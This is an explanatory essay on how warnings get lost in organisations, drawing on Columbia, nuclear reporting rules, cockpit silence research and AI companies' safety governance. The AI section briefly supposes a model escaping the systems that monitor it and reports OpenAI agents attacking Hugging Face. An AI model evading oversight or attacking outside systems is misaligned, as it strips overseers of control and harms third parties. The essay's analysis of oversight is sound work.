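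The request came up several more times with people who couldn't settle it. Mike Card, a manager in NASA's headquarters safety office, raised it with two other safety officials, including Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior one. O'Connor left it to the shuttle's managers. Barbara Conte, who worked in mission control, offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the same managers would have to agree. Conte raised it with a flight director anyway, and he checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue". On 29 January the head of NASA's spaceflight office finally told Card that the office would accept an offer of pictures as long as taking them didn't interfere with the flight, but nobody took any.

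### What dropped out of the summaries

The Debris Assessment Team finished most of its analysis by 24 January. It had used a program called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the program usually overestimated damage and didn't allow for the tiles' tougher inner layer. But the tests behind Crater had used pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger than that (the engineers thought it might be 640 times larger). The program's record of overestimating damage from small pieces was therefore little reason to discount its prediction for this one.

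At seven that morning, the team presented its work to Don McCormack, the manager responsible for engineering support. The room was so full that people lined the hallway outside. The engineers said they had found no threat to flight safety, but stressed that they were unsure where the foam had hit and were using Crater far outside its tested range. One slide had a reassuring headline that called the test data conservative. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) points out that the huge difference in size between the foam and the test pieces appeared only at the bottom of the slide.

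An hour later, McCormack summarised the briefing aloud to Ham's team, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but also said that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham asked whether this meant only that some tiles would need replacing after landing, and McCormack agreed. An uncertain estimate was now being treated as a repair job. Nobody asked a technical question, and some of those listening by telephone couldn't hear part of the discussion. The official minutes don't mention the debris, so anyone relying on them wouldn't have known that even a repair might be needed.

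Rocha wrote on 26 January that the last case his team had studied posed no safety issue, and the next day he and his colleagues told a manager that they agreed with the overall conclusion. So the managers did not ignore a clear warning from the engineers. But the engineers still wanted the pictures. They had answered whether their calculations showed a danger, and nobody had asked them how much they trusted those calculations.

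People also chose who would see good news and who would see bad news. Bob Daugherty, an engineer at another NASA centre, worried that heat might get into the wheel well and burst the tires. In the evenings, when astronauts weren't using the simulator, he ran simulated landings with two flat tires. He sent the favourable results to a wide group that included Rocha, but sent the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers in Houston.

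On 1 February hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge, and Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. As Furniss reported for FlightGlobal in 2003, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. A study for the board later suggested that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had confirmed the damage early in the flight, though a rescue would have been very risky. So Ham's belief that nothing could be done, which was one of the reasons nobody looked for damage, was at least doubtful.

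### Why people learn to discount alarms

NASA's response to foam strikes on the shuttle is an example of normalisation of deviance, since each safe landing made the next report look like another false alarm. But warnings lose force even when competent people pass them on, because real dangers are usually rare.

Suppose an automatic monitor raises 1,000 alerts in a month, and 10 of them are real. A reviewer recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. She then passes on:

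- 0.9 × 10 = 9 real alerts;
- 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 false ones.

That makes about 58 alerts, of which 15% are real. The reviewer is right about 95% of the alerts she sees, but her manager gets more than five false alarms for every real one because so many more of the alerts she reviews are harmless. If the alerts reach him in random order, there is a 43% chance that his first five are all false. If he then assumes the next one is false too, he will usually be right.

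Suppose he copes by reading only half of what she sends, chosen roughly at random. He will see four or five of the ten real dangers, although she caught nine. She may think her warnings are getting through, and he may not realise he is missing any real dangers, because most of the alerts he skipped were harmless.

Whether he is right to discount the alerts depends on how long each check takes and how much harm a missed danger would do. He has to check six or seven alerts to find one real danger. If each check takes half a day, that is a little over three days' work, which is worthwhile to catch a reactor meltdown but not a wrongly printed invoice. People who discount alarms tend to respond to how often the alarms are wrong, but they should also consider what would happen if they ignored a real one.

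If the reviewer recognised 99% of the real alerts instead of 90%, the share of real ones among those she passes on would rise only from 15% to 17%. If she passed on 1% of the false alerts instead of 5%, it would rise to 48%. If she kept her original error rates and a second reviewer with the same rates checked the alerts she passed on, it would rise to 77%, but they would miss two of the ten real dangers instead of one. The figures for two reviewers assume that they make their mistakes independently.

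Regulators can also miss serious warnings among minor reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) changed the rules so that plants would send fewer reports, or none, about events of little or no safety significance. This should make the remaining reports easier to take seriously. But somebody has to decide beforehand which events are insignificant, and a stuck valve that does no damage can look insignificant even though the same fault could be dangerous at full power.

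### Making a warning rise by itself

A warning is less likely to get lost if its progress doesn't depend on anyone's persistence. An organisation can arrange this with four rules, which work best together.

The organisation sets severity triggers in advance. Each trigger pairs a fact that people can check, such as "debris larger than anything we have tested", with a required response. With a trigger like that, the Debris Assessment Team would have had a right to its pictures without having to prove a "mandatory need". The board recommended going further and making pictures of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, so that nobody would have to ask. A trigger is also harder to distort than a judgement made by someone who knows that a serious label will delay the next launch.

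Each kind of warning also needs a named receiver, with a deputy for when that person is away. The receiver doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, but must know who can and pass the warning to them. Rocha then wouldn't have had to choose between his own department and the managers running the flight. And if anyone who gets a warning by mistake has to forward it to the receiver, they can't use the wrong channel as an excuse to turn it away.

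Hallman sent his question to a suitable person at Babcock & Wilcox, Karrasch, but having a named receiver wasn't enough. The question also needed a deadline after which it would go to the next level without anyone having to complain. If Karrasch had had thirty days to answer, the question would have reached his superior in early September 1978 and, if the superior didn't answer either, a vice president in October, more than five months before the accident. If each person neglects one warning in five, independently of the others, all three levels would neglect the same warning less than one time in a hundred.

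Part 21 of the NRC's rules sets a deadline of this sort. A company that discovers a possible defect in certain safety equipment or services has 60 days to evaluate it. If it hasn't finished by then, it must send the NRC an interim report, so the regulator hears about unfinished evaluations as well as confirmed defects. Part 21 may not have covered Dunn's concern, which was about what operators should do with equipment that worked.

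Deadlines cause problems of their own if there are too many false alarms. If the manager in the example above left a fifth of the 58 alerts unanswered, about 12 would go to his superiors, and 10 of those would be false. His superiors might then learn to discount the alerts too. It would be better to reserve automatic escalation for warnings that meet a severity trigger, and to settle the rest lower down.

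The last rule is closure, which means that whoever raised the warning gets a recorded answer. People can close a warning just to meet a deadline, without fixing its cause. After foam hit Challenger in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, but the paperwork didn't mention any fix for the foam coming off the tank. A useful answer includes the decision, who made it and why, and the person who raised the warning can object if it doesn't deal with the problem. With such an answer, Dunn could have seen that his instructions had not gone out, and Rocha could have learned that nobody had considered his request.

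### What a timed rule does not catch

American nuclear plants have worked under such triggers and deadlines for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, better known as 10 CFR 50.72, lists the events that a plant must report to the NRC and how quickly. Among them are:

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| One hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its licence conditions to protect the public |
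| Four hours | Operators begin a shutdown that the licence requires, or emergency cooling water enters the reactor in response to a genuine signal |
| Eight hours | The plant finds that one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded |

The report goes to a named post, the Headquarters Operations Officer, over a dedicated notification system. The NRC says it requires these calls because it may have to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. The eCFR shows that Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, keeps the same three deadlines.

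The rule makes it hard for managers to delay reporting bad news while they discuss how bad it is. The person on shift only has to check what happened against a list, not persuade anyone that it matters. But the time limit for reporting starts only when somebody recognises that an event is on the list. At Davis-Besse in 2002, the most damaged barrier in the plant went unreported until someone looked under the boric acid. The deadlines also apply only to the plant. The rule doesn't specify how soon the NRC must reply, or what it must do with the information.

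Faster notification would not have prevented the Three Mile Island accident either. Today's rule would require a call within four hours about the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, because emergency cooling water had entered the reactor, but the NRC knew about that event at the time and investigated it. The control rooms never received the conclusion drawn from it, that operators elsewhere would make the same mistake and that at full power it could destroy a core. A conclusion like this doesn't happen at a definite time, so it is difficult to put on a list of events with reporting deadlines. It usually begins as one engineer's opinion, and other engineers may have sound reasons to disagree. An organisation needs a separate route for such opinions, with a longer deadline and someone who must answer them.

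A timed rule also can't help with a warning that nobody sends. On 22 January, after learning that the shuttle programme wouldn't ask for pictures, Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it. He told the board this was because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

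## Why people stay silent, and what makes them speak

Rocha kept his e-mail to himself because of an unstated rule that many employees follow. In 2011 the organisational researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson published a study of such rules, based on interviews at a large company and later surveys. They described five common beliefs. Employees think they shouldn't go over the boss's head, embarrass the boss in public, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. Employees also believe that the boss will take criticism of a project personally and that speaking up will hurt their careers. Detert and Edmondson argue that people bring these beliefs from earlier experience, so a new manager who welcomes criticism may still not hear any.

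### What holds people back

Suppose a junior nurse thinks a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee. She may fear he will punish her for saying so, or expect him to carry on regardless. She may doubt that she read the chart correctly. Or she may defer to his rank and assume he knows something she doesn't.

A simple inequality shows how these reasons fit together. Speaking up is worthwhile for her if

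r × a × b > c,

where r is the chance that she is right, a is the chance that he acts on what she says, b is the harm this would prevent, and c is what speaking costs her. Doubt lowers r, futility lowers a, and fear of punishment raises c. Deference to rank can do all three. If r is 20% and a is 25%, the harm has to be more than twenty times as bad as the cost of speaking. Halving the cost reduces this to ten times, and so does doubling the chance that he acts. But if she is sure that he will ignore her, no amount of protection makes it worthwhile to speak.

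People don't always weigh the consequences before deciding whether to speak. An airliner's first officer, or second pilot, will probably die too if the captain flies into a mountain, so speaking up should be worth almost any consequence. Some first officers keep quiet anyway, which makes more sense if they are following a habit.

*Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) argues that first officers stay silent because people in general give more weight to the views of anyone with higher status. Airlines used to blame overbearing captains and timid first officers. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an accident in icing conditions in which the first officer, who had 2,109 flight hours and little experience of ice, did not speak up. The captain had 13,935 hours, and colleagues called him a "guru".

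Rank also affects whom people believe. On another flight, a flight attendant kept reporting that conditions in the cabin were getting worse, but neither pilot took her seriously. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain began to consider that the problem might be worse than fumes only when an off-duty first officer confirmed the attendant's reports. Chemicals in the cargo compartment were reacting, and part of the cabin floor had begun to sink.

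Cabin crew have further reasons to hesitate. Wiener and a co-author found that some doubted their information was accurate or important, some feared a rebuke, and some misunderstood the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. At Dryden, Ontario, in March 1989, snow built up on the wings of an Air Ontario jet before takeoff. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that several passengers, the flight attendants and two of the airline's captains travelling as passengers noticed it. The cabin crew were reluctant to pass on the passengers' concerns. The plane crashed just after takeoff, killing 24 people.

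### How often airline crews stay silent

One of an airline's main protections against a pilot's mistake is the other pilot, who is supposed to monitor the one flying and challenge errors. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) re-examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which investigators had already faulted the crew. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged mistake was one the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

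Crews failed to challenge 11 of 73 procedural errors (15%), such as skipping a checklist, compared with 28 of 51 poor tactical decisions (55%). A first officer can point to a written rule when the captain skips a checklist, but objecting to a decision may seem like a challenge to the captain's authority. Objecting is harder still when the captain is failing to do something, such as abandon a bad landing approach, because there may be no obvious moment to speak and the first officer can keep hoping that the captain will act.

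More than half the first officers were in their first year in the job. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the two pilots were on their first day flying together, which may also have made it harder to object. The NTSB could not tell from the records whether a first officer had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet, so it is unclear how many of the 31 accidents were caused by silence.

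Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, dealt with this problem by asking crew members about occasions when they had recognised a safety concern. Their 1,751 respondents, all from one European airline, said that they had kept quiet about half the time. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that reproduces parts of the study, gives the results by rank:

| Rank | How often they spoke up | Most common reasons for staying silent |
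|---|---|---|
| Captain | 87% | Damaging a relationship (53%), effect on others (24%) |
| First officer | 31% | Damaging a relationship (43%), futility (33%) |
| Purser (chief flight attendant) | 28% | Conflict between safety and efficiency (70%), punishment (67%) |
| Flight attendant | 58% | Punishment (81%), futility (51%) |

Captains and first officers worried most about their relationship with the other pilot, whom they might have to work with for days. Protection from dismissal does little to ease that worry. Pursers spoke up least, perhaps because they had to deal with both the pilots and the demands of cabin service.

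Only 14% of captains, 13% of first officers and almost no cabin crew said that inexperience had kept them quiet. Self-doubt may be more common than reported, because people who talked themselves out of a concern might not remember having had one. All the figures depend on respondents' memory and honesty, and crews at other airlines may differ.

### Teams in which people speak

Edmondson studied 51 teams at an American manufacturer for a paper published in 1999. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is a safe place to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Members rated statements about their team, including one about whether it would hold a mistake against them. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, which included discussing errors and seeking feedback, and teams that did more of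 this performed better. The study did not measure accidents. It also measured psychological safety, learning behaviour and performance at roughly the same time, so success may have made some teams feel safe.

Amy Edmondson's study of drug errors in hospitals shows why silence is hard to measure by counting reports. She had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors, probably because nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes. A manager who rewards departments for filing few reports may therefore be rewarding silence.

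### Asking someone to disagree

An organisation that hears too little dissent can appoint someone to disagree. In 1587, the Catholic Church gave one official the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that such a devil's advocate could replace a person who really disagreed, and tested this in two experiments.

She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury in groups of four. The other members' messages were written in advance. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. The fourth member either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or made the same argument after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced sincere dissent then thought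 about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared how a sincere dissenter and three kinds of devil's advocate affected the solutions people proposed to a management problem. One advocate's real opinion was unknown, one was known to disagree with her assigned argument, and one was known to believe it. The sincere dissenter prompted more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the advocates. This is surprising for the advocate who believed her argument, because she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't persuade her to change her mind.

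*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result from a study of 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely than groups with a devil's advocate to look only for information that supported their preferred option. But a devil's advocate may still help. In an experiment reported by Roberto (2012), groups trying to solve a mystery did much better with a devil's advocate than without one. That experiment did not include sincere dissenters. Its advocate could also question the others freely, while Nemeth's had to follow a script, which may partly explain the different results.

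If an engineer already thinks a launch is unsafe, her manager should let her argue that as her own view. Asking her to "play devil's advocate" could give the others a reason to discount what she says. If nobody disagrees, it makes sense to look for someone who does, perhaps from another team, before asking anyone to play devil's advocate.

### Training crews to speak and captains to listen

Two accidents in the 1970s persuaded airlines to train pilots to work together. At Tenerife on 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its takeoff in fog while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear of the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior, replied firmly that it was, and the engineer did not press the point. The planes collided, killing 583 people.

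In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while they dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel but never made the captain understand how little time they had left. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be more assertive. This training became known as crew resource management (CRM).

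*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted, though often in a simulator. The review could not establish whether the training had reduced accidents. Accidents are rare, and an airline that had one every twenty years would need many decades of records to show that training had halved the rate. Flying was also becoming safer for other reasons. According to the NTSB's study, the passenger death rate on US airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1986–88, when CRM training was still voluntary and many pilots had not had it.

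In 1997 GAO examined 169 accidents involving major US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance had contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, about 15 accidents, the pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly. This shows that the problem persisted, but not how many accidents CRM training had prevented.

Cockpit recordings provide more direct evidence of what crews do. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They identified each remark in which a pilot or flight engineer raised a hazard, and recorded how colleagues responded. After about 1981, when CRM began, colleagues responded better to such remarks, but crews made fewer of them. Perhaps crews made fewer because they didn't have to repeat a concern that the captain had already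 taken seriously. The researchers point out that their data exclude flights where a warning prevented an accident, so the transcripts can't settle whether CRM works.

The improvements were concentrated at airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less inclined to accept inequalities of power as normal. The odds that a junior crew member's remark raised a hazard were about a third lower where power distance was 50 points higher on a scale of roughly 100. The researchers used a score for each airline's home country, since they didn't know where individual pilots came from. They conclude that training should take more account of local culture.

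The NTSB's study cites research by NASA and the FAA showing that pilots' attitudes tend to return to their former level unless CRM training is repeated. It also suggests a simulator exercise in which the pilot who is flying makes a deliberate mistake, so that the other pilot has to notice it and object. Pilots might pick up bad habits from rehearsing errors, but the NTSB thought the benefit outweighed this risk. The exercise also gives captains practice in hearing an objection without taking offence. But in *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*, a later presentation on the NTSB's website, Sumwalt still called poor monitoring "The Problem that Never Went Away".

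### Reporting to someone who can't punish you

CRM deals with what pilots say to each other during a flight. Pilots may also need to tell other crews about a mistake afterwards, which can mean admitting that they broke a rule. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

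The FAA set up a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports the following year. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the people involved and return a slip to the pilot as proof of filing.

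Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use safety reports made to NASA to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. FAA policy also lets a pilot who broke a rule avoid a fine or suspension by reporting the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

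NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives pilots a selfish reason to report, but mainly when they may have broken a rule themselves. A first officer who is worried about her captain's judgement gains much less from reporting. Because of this uneven incentive, the reports can't show how common a problem is, but they can show how it happens. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues used them in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* to study lapses in monitoring, most of which would never have led to an accident investigation. NASA can alert the FAA and airlines to a hazard, but it can't make them act.

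### Protected disagreement in nuclear power

A nuclear worker who warns about a problem at a plant often can't remain anonymous, because few people know about it. US rules therefore try to protect workers whose identity is known. Under 10 CFR 50.7, companies that run nuclear plants, and their contractors, may not dismiss or otherwise penalise employees for raising safety concerns with their employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can fine a company that breaks this rule or act against its licence. To seek reinstatement or lost pay, an employee must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the alleged retaliation.

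In those cases the law puts much of the burden of proof on the employer. The employee has to show that raising the concern contributed to the penalty. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. But a ruling may take years, and it can't repair relationships with colleagues, which the airline pilots in Bienefeld and Grote's survey worried about most. The rule also doesn't require anyone to fix the problem the employee reported.

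The NRC has a separate process for its own staff, who can file a differing professional opinion if they disagree with an established position. A panel reviews the opinion, and includes someone from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process to argue that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that they met the earthquake requirements in their licence. The agency rejected his view and turned down his appeal in September 2014. Unlike Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox, Peck got a reasoned answer from someone who was required to give one.

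A formal process for dissent helps only if staff trust it, and the number of opinions filed is a poor measure of trust. Few filings may mean that people agreed, that managers settled disputes informally, or that nobody dared to file. In 2016, seven engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission were worried about an electrical design flaw in nearly every American reactor. They petitioned their own agency as private citizens, through a procedure meant for the public. This suggests that the internal routes had not satisfied them, although seven people can't represent a staff of thousands.

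### When people speak and nobody has to act

Encouraging people to speak may not be enough to solve the problem. In the cockpit transcripts, Noort and colleagues found that somebody raised a hazard in all but two of the 172 accidents. This doesn't contradict the NTSB's findings, because a crew can mention one danger and leave the fatal error unchallenged.

In 1993, as a Kalitta cargo jet approached Guantanamo Bay, the flight engineer warned twice about its low airspeed. His colleagues, who were trying to find a strobe light on the ground, ignored him, and the plane stalled and crashed. On TWA 514, according to Noort and colleagues, the first officer repeatedly remarked on the altimeter, but the captain was trying to see the ground and did not acknowledge him. The first officer's wording may have made his remarks easier to overlook, since he said that he hated "the altitude jumping around",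 not that they were too low.

Better listening would not have prevented every accident. In 82 of the accidents, colleagues responded well to every concern the researchers recorded. Some warnings came too late, and some crews faced problems they couldn't fix, such as engines damaged by ice. Crews raised fewer hazards when colleagues responded badly, but this accounted for only about 4% of the variation between accidents.

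Some airlines have a procedure for first officers whose warnings are ignored. In the version reproduced in *Speaking Up?*, the first officer says first that he is concerned, then that he is uncomfortable, and finally that the situation is unsafe. If the captain still doesn't respond, the first officer must take control of the aircraft. With fixed wording, the first officer doesn't have to decide how blunt to be, and the captain knows what will happen if he ignores it. The procedure is less useful when the captain answers that everything is fine, as KLM's captain did at Tenerife. The crew then needs a rule for what to do while they disagree, such as abandoning the takeoff until they have checked that the runway is clear.

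## Who owns safety decisions at AI companies

At an AI company, the staff who test a model may think it too dangerous to release while the researchers who built it think the tests overstate the danger. More testing may not settle the disagreement, and someone still has to decide. The first safety frameworks were vague about who. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three frameworks in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the three went further than an intention to explore oversight by boards or outside parties. Most later frameworks describe who decides, in varying detail.

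### Advice, decision and oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

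Suppose tests suggest a new model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, which would put it at OpenAI's High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (Peters, 2024) reported that the board's committee would have the authority to delay launches.

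OpenAI's leadership may choose an option that the advisory group opposed, so the group has less power than SUBSAFE's technical authority. The board can correct that choice, but it gets some of its information from the people it oversees, because company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations. The arrangement does have an advantage, because a chief executive who personally accepts a risk can't claim afterwards that the experts approved it.

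The framework does require OpenAI's leadership to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical threshold, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the company judges whether a model has reached the threshold, writes the standard and can change the framework without outside approval. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework as its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described the changes as a tightening, and experience with real models may well justify them.

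OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026, was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland responsible for complying with the EU's code. The Irish company's board also oversees risk for EU purposes. Like the nuclear rules on operators, these assignments identify the responsible organisation but not the responsible person.

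The two documents also set different thresholds for severe harm. The older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk of 500 deaths would fall under only the newer document, so staff working from the older one could reasonably conclude that it was outside their job.

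### How other developers divide the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the role of responsible scaling officer. Under the 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They reported the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. He understood the models well, but he was also responsible for some of the research whose risks he had to judge.

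Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval to internal councils, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month left it to a leadership team. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 provided for a risk owner in each area of danger, such as cyberattacks.

| Company and version | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule or takes part above them |
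|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The board, through its safety committee |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Evaluation staff, with comments from inside and outside reviewers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The board and the trust receive the decision |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safety staff, who draw up a response plan | Councils such as the AGI Safety Council | A Google-wide compliance council may take part |
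| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | No separate body named |
| xAI, August 2025 | A risk owner for each area | No post named | No separate body named |

xAI's risk owners come closest to the single-point accountability that nuclear plants aim for. However, an owner who lacks the power to stop a release also needs to know whom to persuade. A council has the opposite weakness, which is authority without a single owner.

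In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful company which stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change also weakens the position of anyone inside Anthropic who wants to stop. Besides showing that the safeguards are inadequate, that person must now show that Anthropic is far enough ahead, which depends on what rivals have not yet released.

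A company can still slow down without a pledge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says that Anthropic delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incident. But a voluntary delay gives safety staff no commitment to cite the next time they want to slow work down.

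### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly changed who does its safety work. In May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. That October it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for such systems.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Mia Glaese had taken the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

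Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that safety work should be part of model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. His argument is reasonable, because a safety team that first sees a model two weeks before release can suggest a filter but can't change how the model learned. The safety engineers in Houston had a similar problem, since they knew too little about Marshall's booster rockets.

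The argument against this arrangement is that Glaese is now responsible both for advancing research and for finding reasons to delay it. If a safety lead wants two more weeks of tests and a research lead wants to start the next training run, the dispute goes to someone responsible for both safety and research, as it would have at Marshall. Whether this matters at OpenAI depends on things an organisation chart doesn't show, such as who sets Jain's pay and whether she can take a disagreement past Glaese to the board.

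One early sign favours Chen. After OpenAI tightened its rules in August, Glaese told reporters that researchers whose training runs fell short would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). A joint head can give research staff that order directly, whereas a separate safety head would have to ask someone else to give it. But Glaese spoke a month after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, when the company had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Enforcing the rules in a quiet month before an important launch would be a harder test.

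### A team that may or may not have closed

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, repeated the report and added that the work had gone to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied the next day that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

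Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks. OpenAI says this gives each risk an expert owner and puts them all under one head. The other side says, as Constantin put it, that no single team holds the whole picture any more.

An example from OpenAI's framework shows why someone needs to consider all the risks together. A model that is good at hacking and can work for a long time without human direction might get around the systems that confine and monitor it. OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk, including biological ones. The leader for cybersecurity would see one part of that danger and the leader for biology another. The hazard over the Potomac arose in a similar way.

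In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for combining the evidence. The team gathered research, tests and forecasts into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group, collected proposed remedies from other departments and ran safety drills. Jain could do the same job now, since the three leaders report to her, but she also has to run the rest of safety systems.

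Another possible owner is the head of preparedness, a post OpenAI advertised in December 2025 to lead the strategy and execution of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Engadget reported that the post was still filled in July 2026, but when OpenAI replied to The Next Web in August, it named only Jain. Outsiders can't tell which of the two is responsible for noticing when a cyber risk becomes a biological one, and it would matter much more if their own staff couldn't tell either.

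### Google's responsibility team

Google made almost the opposite move. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move in early September from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to the company's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

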